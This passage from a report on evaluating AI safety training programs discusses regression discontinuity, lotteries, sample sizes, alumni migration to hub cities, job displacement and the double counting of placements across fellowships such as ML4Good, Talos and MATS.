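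Economists have distrusted matching since the 1980s, when comparisons based on surveys repeatedly failed to reproduce the results of randomized trials. One much-studied comparison group came from a survey of 15,992 American adults, which was too small to find people who resembled the trainees in age, location and past earnings at once. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used tax records covering 327 million adults instead. They used machine learning to predict what 105,216 participants in job training would have earned without the training, based on their work histories, industries, demographics and neighborhoods. They checked the method against 37 randomized trials and found that its typical error was comparable to the trials' own and 60% smaller than that of the older methods.

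No AI safety program has data like that, so the result is poor support for matching 20 alumni on a few answers from a form. But Chetty and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't observe motivation, so they use the trials to learn how wrong their estimates tend to be, then apply that margin of error to programs that nobody has randomized. An AI safety program could do something similar by running a lottery and a near-miss comparison in the same year, which would show others how far off the near-miss comparison was. The study is also mildly encouraging for people who count placements, because the programs that put more participants into jobs in their target sector raised earnings the most.

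### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

Even among applicants close to the cutoff, those with higher scores may do better with or without the program. Regression discontinuity uses the scores to adjust for this. The analyst plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

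Suppose alumni have a placement rate of 50% and scored five points above the cutoff on average, while rejected applicants have a rate of 30% and scored three points below it. If the placement rate rises by one percentage point with each extra point scored, on both sides of the cutoff, the eight-point difference in scores accounts for eight of the 20 percentage points between the groups. The remaining 12 percentage points are the program's effect at the cutoff.

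The method needs a numerical score for every applicant in the analysis, a known cutoff and a record of exceptions. If some people with low scores get in, or some with high scores decline, the analyst uses a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. For example, if placements jump by 12 percentage points and attendance jumps by 80, the estimated effect is 15 points for people whose attendance depended on the cutoff.

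Organizers can bias this comparison by raising a favored applicant's score to clear the cutoff. Two possible signs of this are a cluster of applicants just above the cutoff with few just below it, and a sudden difference at the cutoff in facts recorded before the decision, such as age or earlier courses.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to a Dutch program that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The funder used a strict cutoff, so every winner scored higher than every loser. The researchers compared applicants in the two places just above the cutoff with those in the two places just below it.

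| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

The narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants over eight years. Yet their publications and citations didn't jump at the cutoff, so the first grant apparently helped their careers without improving their measured research output. An AI safety fellowship could work the same way, by giving an applicant a well-known name to put on a CV. In a comparison of placement rates, that benefit would appear as an effect of the program even if the fellow had learned nothing.

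The Dutch effect may be unusually large. A replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, covered 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of the people who won early-career funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cutoff, the shares were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from selection, so comparing all winners with all losers can greatly exaggerate the effect of winning funding. The near-cutoff comparison is less clean than the Dutch one because most of these funders had no strict cutoff.

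Start-Up Chile, a government-backed program that gives young companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space, is a closer parallel to a fellowship. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) studied 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, 616 of whom took part. Two months in, participants could compete for a place in a "school" that offered monthly guidance meetings and introductions. Staff generally turned down anyone who scored below 3.6, and the chance of getting a place rose by about 52 percentage points at that score.

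Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that the school, combined with the money and office space, doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8 and tripled the capital companies raised, from $37,000 to $112,000. They found no evidence that the money and office space helped on their own. The estimate for the school is rough because only 59 of the 276 companies that competed got in. Leatherbee was also on the program's advisory board. A second cutoff inside the program let them separate the effect of the teaching from that of the money. Talos could study its reading group and its paid posts in a similar way if it scored fellows before choosing whom to place.

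The study also supports Thomas-Walters's preference for public profiles. Only 9% of applicants answered a survey, whereas 72.4% of participants answered a later one. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee therefore searched the web, including LinkedIn and Facebook, for every company that had applied. An AI safety program that surveyed its alumni and its rejected applicants would probably see a similar gap in response rates.

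### Drawing lots among near-equal applicants

Filling some seats by lottery removes the need to argue that the admitted and rejected applicants were similar. A camp with 20 seats could admit its 12 strongest applicants, then draw eight names from the next 16. The organizers would record the draw and follow all 16 people, counting those who drew a seat as admitted even if they never turned up. Any difference in average outcomes between the two groups of eight would then be due to the program or to chance. Like the other comparisons at the cutoff, this one doesn't measure the program's effect on the top 12.

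Applicants may think a lottery is unfair, since a place can matter a great deal at the start of a career. But if the organizers can't tell the 13th applicant from the 28th, their usual choice is partly arbitrary too. One commenter on the audit suggested explaining the lottery in advance and giving those who miss out a certificate saying they had qualified. A program that runs several camps a year could also offer them seats at a later one, but the comparison would be clean only until that camp began.

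Ryan Kidd raised a different problem with random admission at MATS, where mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest candidates, so MATS can't easily assign them fellows at random. Kidd also thinks that admitting even slightly weaker fellows could waste scarce mentor time. These are good reasons for MATS not to randomize its whole intake. They apply much less to an eight-day bootcamp whose staff choose the participants and teach everyone together, and they don't apply to a comparison of past applicants, because it doesn't affect who is admitted.

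### How many people a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the placement rates of the two groups and *m* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is about:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

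The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large requires roughly four times as many people. The table assumes that 30% of near-misses enter the field and that each cohort provides 20 alumni and 20 near-misses.

| Placement rate of alumni | Difference from near-misses | People needed in each group | Cohorts |
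|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 43 points | 20 | 1 |
| 60% | 30 points | 42 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 points | 93 | 5 |
| 45% | 15 points | 160 | 8 |
| 40% | 10 points | 360 | 18 |
| 35% | 5 points | 1,400 | 70 |

A single cohort can reliably detect only a very large effect. In the earlier example, where ten of 20 alumni and six of 20 near-misses had placements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points. The program could therefore have somewhat reduced its participants' chances of a placement or greatly increased them.

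Even 15 points would be a large effect by the standards of ordinary job training. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combined 56 randomized American studies and found that being offered a place raised employment by two to three percentage points. AI safety programs might well do better on their own measure, because it's easier to change which field an engineer works in than to find work for someone unemployed. But that possibility doesn't justify assuming a 15-point effect to make a study affordable.

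A regression discontinuity needs even more people, because scores and admission are so closely linked that it's hard to separate their effects. In the simplest version, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between applicants' scores and admission. With the cutoff in the middle of the scores, the factor is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve and four if they are spread evenly, matching the figures quoted on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Detecting a 15-point effect would then take 440 to 640 people on each side of the cutoff, or 22 to 32 cohorts.

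Programs can enlarge their samples by including all their rejected applicants, but only if a single line fits the relationship between scores and outcomes across the full range of scores. At ML4Good, most applicants also never reach the interview and so have no final score. Analysts who doubt that a single line fits usually discard people far from the cutoff, which means they need a larger sample to begin with. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, Deke and Dragoset used data from four earlier studies and found that regression discontinuity needed nine to 17 times as many people or schools as a randomized trial, mainly for this reason.

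A lottery doesn't need this multiplier, but the 16-person draw described above adds only eight people to each group. A camp would have to repeat it 20 times to reach 160 people per group.

When a small study finds "no significant difference", people may read that as "no effect". Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees before an effective altruism conference in Australia and again six months later, and compared the changes in their answers with those of people who hadn't attended. This approach, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any gap between the groups that stays the same over time. They found no credible effect on 20 measures, such as events attended and how recently people had applied for jobs. Donations did fall among non-attendees, but probably because some of them gave once a year.

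Only 78 people completed both surveys. A commenter calculated that a study of this size would have a 22.8% chance of detecting a real difference of about 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that an 80% chance would require about 200 people per group. The results are still evidence against large changes in most attendees, since Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects above about 20% on most measures.

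The groups also differed from the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had applied for jobs in it more recently. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half at random. Random admission would make the groups more comparable, but the sample would still be small. With 30 people in each group and a baseline placement rate of 30%, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points.

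### Pooling cohorts and programs

Thomas-Walters concludes that programs should pool their data. ML4Good might have enough on its own, because 12 camps in a year would provide about 240 alumni and 240 narrowly rejected applicants, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. TARA and WhiteBox would need to pool data with other programs or collect it for many years.

Analysts have to calculate the difference between alumni and near-misses within each cohort, then average those differences across cohorts. Combining all alumni into one group and all near-misses into another can show an effect where none exists. Suppose 60% of applicants to one program enter the field whether or not they get in, and 20% of applicants to another do. The first program contributes 20 alumni and five near-misses, and the second contributes 20 alumni and 40 near-misses. Together, 16 of the 40 alumni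 (40%) and 11 of the 45 near-misses (24%) enter the field, a gap of 16 points even though neither program changed anyone's chances.

Analysts should compare applicants by their distance from their own program's cutoff, not by raw scores. A hiring manager who commented on the audit had seen a panel use the same labels for different criteria without noticing, and the final scores didn't show the mismatch. This is even more likely to happen across several programs. Analysts also have to check for duplicates, since someone narrowly rejected by ML4Good in March can graduate from TARA by December.

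An average across programs can show whether narrowly rejected applicants generally do as well as alumni, but not which programs work. If four programs raise the placement rate by 30 percentage points and four do nothing, the average effect is 15 points, and a funder may renew all eight grants. Chetty and colleagues found that the effects of job training varied substantially between locations and over time, even within the same program.

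Small programs should still publish their own comparisons, with the raw counts and the confidence interval, however wide. If ten cohorts each publish a result like "ten of 20 against six of 20" and define a placement the same way, a later analyst can combine them. Programs that want to accelerate careers can also compare the month in which people started their first safety job, which gives more information than whether they had one at 18 months.

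### Whether the people near the cutoff matter

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good and rated hundreds of applicants to AI safety courses doubted that comparisons at the cutoff would measure the right thing. The commenter wrote that in a group of 15, the best three often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that the program exists mainly for those three. A near-miss study compares the 15th applicant with the 16th, who was narrowly rejected. The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team likewise thinks that much of the value of its conferences comes from a few cases.

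Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That is probably true, but a small change for a very productive person can still outweigh a large change for a typical one. Suppose a bootcamp raises a marginal participant's chance of entering the field from 10% to 30%, and a top participant's from 80% to 85%. If the top participant would do 20 times as much good in the field, the bootcamp adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of value through the top participant and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 through the marginal one. If the top participant would do only twice as much good, the bootcamp adds more value through the marginal participant.

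Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff does help a funder decide whether a program should grow from 60 places to 70, since the extra ten people would come from just below it. A funder deciding whether the program should exist at all also needs to know its effect on the strongest applicants. A lottery that included them would measure this, but turning them away would do the most harm if the commenter is right about how much they matter. For those few people, it makes more sense to investigate each career in detail, as Holton and Yagudin did for AI Safety Camp, and to report the findings separately.

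The same commenter pointed out that some cohorts don't have a fixed number of seats. ML4Good might receive 100 applications, find that 15 meet its standard and run a camp for 15, but it would have taken 25 if 25 had met the standard. Start-Up Chile's score of 3.6 was also a standard of this kind. A regression discontinuity can still work here, because it only requires applicants just above and just below the cutoff to be similar. The method has a problem if the organizers look at the scores first and put the cutoff at a natural gap, since the 15th applicant may then be clearly better than the 16th. They can avoid this by writing down the standard before scoring. A lottery is harder to justify, because everyone who qualifies already gets a place.

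### What people do after a rejection

Over 18 months, many rejected applicants apply to other programs, and their success makes the first program look less useful. Suppose any of several similar bootcamps would raise a person's chance of a placement from 30% to 50%. If 40% of one camp's narrowly rejected applicants attend another, their placement rate will be 30% + 0.4 × 20 points, or 38%, and the measured gap between them and the camp's alumni will be 12 points instead of 20.

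Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The 12-point gap is the effect of offering someone this camp when the others exist, and 20 points is the effect of attending a bootcamp compared with attending none. Dividing the 12 by 0.6, the difference between the two groups in the share who attended any bootcamp, gives the 20. A donor to one camp should mostly care about the 12, and a funder deciding whether to support bootcamps in general should care about the 20. Even the 12 may be too low, because a near-miss who attends a second camp may take someone else's place there. To calculate either figure, organizers have to record which other programs each near-miss attended.

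Rejection can also make a program look more useful than it is, by discouraging the people it turns away. Bol and colleagues found that applicants who narrowly missed a grant were much less likely to apply for the next grant, and that this wasn't because they had left academia or moved abroad. LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program, REMIX, rejected them. Without the program, nobody would have received that rejection, so part of the gap between the two groups is harm to the rejected applicants rather than a benefit to the alumni.

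As a free remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. An email such as "you were 22nd for 20 places, and here are three other programs to try" would probably narrow the gap that organizers later measure between alumni and rejected applicants, but it would also keep more people in the field.

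## Alumni who move to hub jobs, and whether those jobs would have been filled anyway

A near-miss comparison can show that a bootcamp helped people get AI safety jobs, but funders may disagree about what those jobs are worth. A funder who supports a program in Warsaw may not have wanted to pay for a hire in London, and the London employer might have found someone just as good anyway.

### The same job under two aims

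Dorota, the hypothetical engineer from Kraków, may have helped the field by moving to London, but Poland lost her. How a regional program should count such moves depends on whether it aims to build the field worldwide or in its own region.

Suppose two bootcamps in central Europe each admit 20 people, all of whom live in the region when they apply.

| After 18 months | Bootcamp A | Bootcamp B |
|---|---|---|
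| AI safety job in a hub | 8 | 1 |
| AI safety job for a hub employer, done remotely from the region | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety job for an employer in the region | 1 | 4 |
| Placement rate, anywhere | 50% | 30% |
| Placement rate, living in the region | 10% | 25% |

A funder who wants a larger field worldwide should prefer Bootcamp A, and one who wants a stronger field in central Europe should prefer Bootcamp B. If Bootcamp A's organizers truthfully told the second funder that half their alumni work in AI safety, the funder might assume that most of them had stayed in the region. A program with both aims should publish the share of alumni who work in AI safety anywhere and the share who do so in the region, and decide before the cohort starts which matters more.

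Some of the eight people who left might have gone to London as ordinary software engineers even if the bootcamp had turned them down. If eight of 20 applicants the bootcamp narrowly rejected also moved to a hub, for any kind of job, the bootcamp probably didn't cause the departures.

### Recording where people live and work

Organizers should ask applicants where they live. If someone from Poland is already studying at Oxford when they apply and later takes a job in London, the bootcamp didn't cause them to leave Poland. At each follow-up, organizers should ask where the person lives, which office they work for, and whether they work there in person.

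An employer's name isn't enough to show whether an alum moved to a hub. RAND Europe, one of the employers Talos lists, has offices in Cambridge and Brussels. Remote work also makes this harder to tell. In the summer of 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised a job for which it preferred someone in London or the San Francisco Bay Area but would consider remote applicants.

Dorota's case shows why programs should keep asking. Suppose she returns to Poland in 2028 and keeps her London job.

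| Date | Lives in | Works for an office in | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, application | Kraków | Kraków | No |
| August 2025, 18 months | London | London (fellowship) | No |
| February 2027, 36 months | London | London | No |
| August 2028, 54 months | Kraków | London | Yes |

If the bootcamp stopped checking in 2027, it would record her as a loss for Poland. Recording only her employer's office would still place her in London in 2028, when she might be running a weekly reading group in Kraków. Organizers can publish these data by country or group them into "hub" and "region", since in a cohort of 20 a reader could easily identify the one person who moved to Japan.

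### What is known about where alumni live

Talos, TARA, WhiteBox and ML4Good don't seem to have published counts of alumni by location. Talos's 70% and TARA's 60% include both people who stayed and people who left, so outsiders can't tell whether the programs mostly build local capacity or send people to the hubs.

Talos Network names employers of its alumni, including the EU AI Office in Brussels, the OECD in Paris and Britain's AI safety institute in London. Talos describes its mission as training European talent, and it evidently counts Britain as part of Europe. Its list of "European" hosts for six-month posts also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. That is reasonable for a program concerned with European policy broadly, but a donor who wants more people working on EU law should ask how many of the 58 alumni in relevant roles work on it.

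TARA is for people who can't move, but it also describes itself as preparation for MATS in Berkeley and LASR Labs in London. In its report on the first cohort, TARA regretted not doing more to guide participants toward such programs. For someone who joined because they couldn't move, a fellowship in Berkeley may still be impractical after the course. The three part-time safety roles that TARA reported may suit these participants better, but it didn't say where the roles were based.

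WhiteBox Research chose Manila partly because Southeast Asia has about 700 million people and hardly any other AI safety training. Fellows could join some of the outside programs WhiteBox hoped they would enter, such as SPAR and Apart Lab, without leaving Manila. WhiteBox also rented an office where fellows could keep working after the program. Counting remote fellowships separately from those abroad would show whether this approach kept people in the region.

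Clay's dataset of more than 600 alumni, described in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, might help researchers answer the question for larger programs. Clay suggested five questions others could study with it, including how many alumni stay in the field and which fellowships supply which employers, but none was about where people live.

### What departure does to the place left behind

Economists who study skilled migration have found that departures can harm the place people leave but can also help it, for example by giving others there a reason to train. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, used records of departing migrants and data from Filipino colleges to study what happened in the Philippines when the United States changed the number of visas available to foreign nurses. When American demand rose, many more students enrolled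 in nursing, and colleges expanded their programs to take them. For each nurse who left, about nine additional nurses qualified.

The Philippines ended up with more nurses because most of the extra students qualified but didn't leave. An AI safety program could have a similar effect if news of a fellow's job in London led more people in Manila to study the subject. But Filipino colleges could add places, whereas a bootcamp with 20 seats will train 20 people however many apply. The extra applicants would have to learn in reading groups or online. Organizers could look for this effect by asking applicants why they applied and whether they knew of an alumnus who had gone abroad.

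Emigrants can also pass knowledge back home. In *Brain Drain or Brain Bank?*, Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011) used patent citations to estimate how much inventors in India learned from inventors nearby and from Indian inventors abroad. On average, emigration reduced the knowledge available to those who stayed, but connections abroad were especially valuable for India's most important inventions. If AI safety research works the same way, a region with only five researchers could suffer badly from losing two of them, even if those two sometimes send useful advice.

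Some people also come back. Gibson and McKenzie (2011) tracked top school students from Tonga, Papua New Guinea and New Zealand, wherever they had gone. Many of the emigrants later returned, more for family and lifestyle reasons than for income, even though they could earn much more abroad. An 18-month follow-up would miss most such returns.

Emigrants can give money as well. Ryan Kidd of MATS advises TARA from abroad and also funded its first cohort, which cost about 19,000 Australian dollars. Programs can track some of these benefits by asking alumni abroad whether they have mentored, hired, referred or funded anyone from the region in the past year. They should report the answers separately, because an hour of mentoring from London doesn't replace a full-time local researcher.

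### Reasons to go and reasons to stay

The best reason to send people to a hub is that experienced mentors are scarce. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organizations lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew. That trust is probably much easier to earn in a London office than in a city with no AI safety employers.

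Personal contacts may matter even more outside research. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed published material on hiring in AI safety in April 2026, thinks contacts are the most promising route to a first job for generalists, the people who run operations, programs and organizations. Żurek had organized effective altruism groups before she did a six-month fellowship in the Bay Area, which gave her a mentor, contacts and time to learn. She couldn't imagine entering this kind of work from outside the field without a similar opportunity.

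Policy jobs provide the clearest reason to stay, because they often depend on location. Żurek points out that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. The people MATS Research interviewed wanted governance candidates who had worked in government, because they thought reading alone couldn't teach how institutions make decisions. Much of what someone learns in a Brussels ministry or a parliament in Seoul would be less useful in California. Local languages also matter, since few national officials will want to negotiate a bill in English.

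It also makes sense to build up work in the region for people who can't leave. If every good alumnus moves away, the next cohort will have nobody local to teach it, and participants with children or sick parents will have no employers nearby. But keeping people in a city with no mentors or jobs could lead them to stop working on AI safety. A program in such a place might do better to send its first few alumni abroad and try to attract some back later.

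### Whether someone else would have done the job

A placement adds to the field only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker. Let *a* be the value of the alumnus's work in the job and *b* the value of the runner-up's work. Let *q* be the chance that the employer would have hired the runner-up rather than leaving the job empty. Then the gain to the employer is, on average:

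gain = *a* − *qb*

Suppose the runner-up would have been 90% as good as the alumnus. If the employer had a 95% chance of hiring the runner-up had the alumnus not taken the job, the gain from the alumnus taking it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15% of the value of the alumnus's work. If that chance was only 20%, the gain is 82%.

The formula leaves out what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains almost a whole person. If the runner-up beats a third candidate to a different safety job, the gain depends on what that candidate does next. If the runner-up goes back to ordinary software work, the field gains only the difference between what the two candidates would have contributed in the original job.

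Displacement can also distort a near-miss comparison. Suppose six of 20 alumni and six of 20 near-misses would have had AI safety jobs if a bootcamp had never run. The bootcamp helps two more alumni get jobs, but both jobs would otherwise have gone to near-misses. Eight alumni and four near-misses now have jobs, a difference of 20 percentage points, but the total is still 12. Even a perfectly run lottery would give the same misleading result, because the program makes the people who lose the draw worse off.

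### A French experiment that measured displacement

To measure displacement, researchers need to compare places with the program to places without it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this across 235 local labor markets in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The program was for young people with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for work for six months or more. Private agencies assigned each of them an adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week, and the government paid the agencies partly according to how many found and kept a job.

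The researchers first randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each area would be offered help (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all), then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. If the program caused displacement, job seekers without an offer should do worse in areas where others were offered help than in areas where nobody was.

After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same areas, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas with no program. Most of the apparent benefit of an offer therefore came from harm to people in the same areas who didn't get one.

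Only about a third of those offered the program enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found a long-term job because of the program, and 48 people outside it missed out on one. These estimates are imprecise, so the program may not have reduced employment, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it created no jobs overall. An ordinary evaluation, which compares people only within the areas that had the program, would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained per 1,000 participants.

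The gains had also disappeared after 12 months, as the other job seekers caught up. The program had mostly helped people find work a few months sooner, while the others had to wait longer.

Displacement was worst in the weakest labor markets, where people not offered the program's help were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas with no program. Elsewhere, the researchers found no significant displacement. For long fixed-term contracts, displacement was about three times the average in occupations where most job seekers were graduates like those in the program. But the effect appeared mainly among men, which the researchers couldn't explain, and it didn't clearly grow as the share of people getting help rose.

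The exact numbers don't apply to AI safety. The French advisers mainly helped people search for jobs, whereas a good technical course teaches skills that employers may lack. Someone with a rare skill can do work that nobody else would have done. But junior AI safety researchers resemble the graduates in crowded occupations, because they have similar training to one another and apply for the same few jobs.

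### Which AI safety jobs are hard to fill

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Some will be finishing their second fellowship, but the number is still very large for a field that BlueDot thinks employs a few thousand people. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a bootcamp alumnus who gets a junior research job has probably beaten other well-qualified applicants.

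According to Żurek, the field is short of senior researchers who can mentor others, and especially of research managers, who don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. It also lacks experienced operations staff, people who can run training programs, and grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 worldwide. Information security skills are in demand too. Żurek is least confident about policy work, because employers have published so little, but the available evidence suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both policy and the technology.

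A job can be hard to fill even when many people apply. Żurek has heard that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard. She acknowledges that her review has limits. She had been in AI safety for only four months, and much of her evidence came from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

The MATS interviews suggest that the shortage of senior researchers makes junior candidates more likely to displace one another. If a team has one experienced researcher who can supervise three people, it will hire three juniors however many good ones apply, so an additional fellowship graduate can only take another applicant's place. Some large organizations also had fixed headcounts, which have the same effect. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems did more of it.

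Training a future research manager could add jobs by making it possible to hire several juniors. Training a founder could too, since founders usually create jobs rather than take one. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started AI safety organizations. A regional program should therefore count founders separately and record how many people they employ, noting that their funders might otherwise have paid for a different organization.

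### Asking employers about the runner-up

Alumni rarely know who else applied, so programs have to ask employers. None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited had published anything on whether someone equally good would have filled the job. The only organization she found that came close was 80,000 Hours, which also helps employers find candidates. It reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. That is useful, but the employer might have had an equally good person on its own list.

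Thomas-Walters suggests asking the hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who else was in the final group and what the organization would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. Organizers don't need the runner-up's name. They could offer a few answers to choose from:

| Without the alumnus, the employer would have | What the placement added for the employer |
|---|---|
| Hired someone about as good | Very little |
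| Hired someone weaker | The difference between the two |
| Searched again | The work done in the months saved, and any difference in quality |
| Left the job empty | All of the alumnus's work |
| Not created the job | All of the alumnus's work, minus whatever else the money would have paid for |

A manager who has worked with someone for a year will find it hard to imagine the team without them, so it is better to ask at the time of the hire whether someone else could have filled the job. Even then, managers may exaggerate to please a program that sends them good candidates for free. They are more likely to be candid if someone outside the program asks. It also helps to ask the same question about recent hires who didn't attend the program, because if managers call everyone they hire irreplaceable, their answers about alumni are weak evidence that the jobs would have been hard to fill without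 them.

Organizers should also ask whether the runner-up had attended the same program. If five alumni of one bootcamp apply for a job and one gets it, the bootcamp can count a placement, but the employer might otherwise have hired one of the other four. In that case, the bootcamp may have improved the employer's choice even if it mattered little that this particular alumnus got the job.

A bootcamp with six placements can ask all six employers in an afternoon what they would have done without the alumnus. Suppose three would have hired someone equally good, one would have hired someone weaker, one would have searched for another four months, and one created the job for the alumnus. The organizers could then report six placements, three of which made a clear difference to the employer. They would still need a near-miss comparison or a judgment about each career to assess whether those three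 people would have entered the field without the bootcamp.

### Screening as a service to employers

A commenter on the audit argued that programs help employers even when they don't change who enters the field, because they identify good candidates and save employers the cost of finding them. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

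The MATS interviews support this argument. Employers with little time to supervise need to avoid bad hires, and a fellowship lets them see how someone works over several months. Some wanted more time, because three months often wasn't enough to tell who could work independently. Others proposed four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. If screening is the main benefit, a short trial might provide it more cheaply than a fellowship that also teaches.

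Even specialists have difficulty finding candidates. In searches that 80,000 Hours runs for employers, about half of the people hired were never in its database of candidates. Regional programs could help by finding people whom recruiters in London don't know. But those employers did find someone to hire, so the programs may make searches faster or cheaper for them rather than add people to the field.

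Reputation is weaker evidence of this benefit than it looks. Talos's claim to rank second in the world is based on a survey described in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). The 38 leaders surveyed suggested good ways for people to build their skills, and the Talos fellowship came second on the resulting list, after BlueDot's courses and before MATS. The list doesn't show how many people these leaders hired from Talos or how much time the fellowship saved them.

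Screening is also more useful in some programs than in others. A host that works with a Talos fellow for six months learns a lot about that person. ML4Good's staff see participants for only eight days, so an employer would learn much less from their recommendation. A funder can count the time that screening saves employers, but should keep it separate from the number of people added to the field. A program that saves ten employers 40 hours each has saved 400 hours of skilled work, which is valuable but is less than three months of one person's time.

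### Hub research jobs and regional policy jobs

Nobody has measured displacement in AI safety, so any comparison between kinds of jobs has to be inferred from what people report about hiring. Displacement is probably high for junior research jobs in the hubs, because thousands of fellows are finishing programs and can apply from anywhere, while employers can hire only as many as they can supervise. Displacement is likely much lower for researchers who can work without supervision, since employers report trouble finding them and may leave a job empty rather than lower their standard.

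Displacement is probably lower in regional policy jobs, because rules on citizenship, language and location exclude most of the people who would compete for a job in London. Żurek estimates that the number of people finishing governance fellowships each year is in the mid-hundreds, far fewer than in research, and at least a few of those programs have not filled all their places. If a ministry in Warsaw hires for a general AI policy job, the runner-up may be a capable lawyer who has never thought about the risks from advanced AI, so an alumnus might do quite different work.

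The runner-up could also have achieved more in the job than the alum who got it. A lawyer with ten years in the ministry may achieve more than a recent graduate who has read widely about AI risk but doesn't know how to get a draft past the finance department. Government jobs in Brussels can attract hundreds of good applicants, and the ministry would rarely leave one of these jobs unfilled.

A program that pays for a post may add a job rather than fill an existing one. Talos Network is raising money for posts in European government institutions that it says couldn't otherwise exist, partly because some institutions won't accept staff funded entirely by one American donor. If so, the fellows in those posts displace nobody. But if a host would have found the money itself, Talos has only saved it a salary. Talos could check by asking each host what it would have done without the offer.

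Thomas-Walters proposes testing where talent is scarce by collecting data on how long jobs stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply and why searches fail. Comparing these figures for research jobs in London and policy jobs in Brussels would be a good start. If the Brussels jobs fill just as quickly, with equally strong finalists, there is little reason to assume that a regional policy placement adds more than a research placement in a hub.

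## Dividing credit among several programs

Even when a job would have stayed empty without an alumnus, several programs may have helped to fill it. Dorota's reading group, bootcamp and London fellowship each count her, the invented engineer from Kraków, as a placement.

Counting the same person at several programs is harmless if a reader only wants to know what became of one program's alumni, but it misleads a funder who adds up the counts. Suppose a funder gives €100,000 to each of three programs, and each reports ten placements, or €10,000 per placement. If four people attended all three programs, six attended two and six attended only one, the 30 placements represent 16 people, and the funder paid €18,750 per person.

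*Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey Savoie, 2018) describes the same problem among charities. Four organizations might each spend $500 persuading the same person to donate $1,000. Each can report raising $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie compares this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated deaths from different diseases. When a staff member added up the estimates for the four leading causes of death in one poor country, the sum was higher than the country's total deaths.

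### How often alumni attend several programs

The size of the problem depends on how many alumni attend more than one program. The best evidence is a dataset of 647 people that Clay described in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* in January 2026 (Thomas-Walters's audit dates it to January 2024, apparently by mistake). Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni of nine fellowships, of which only Talos is a regional program: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart Lab, PIBBSS, IAPS and Tarbell.

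Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so about 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

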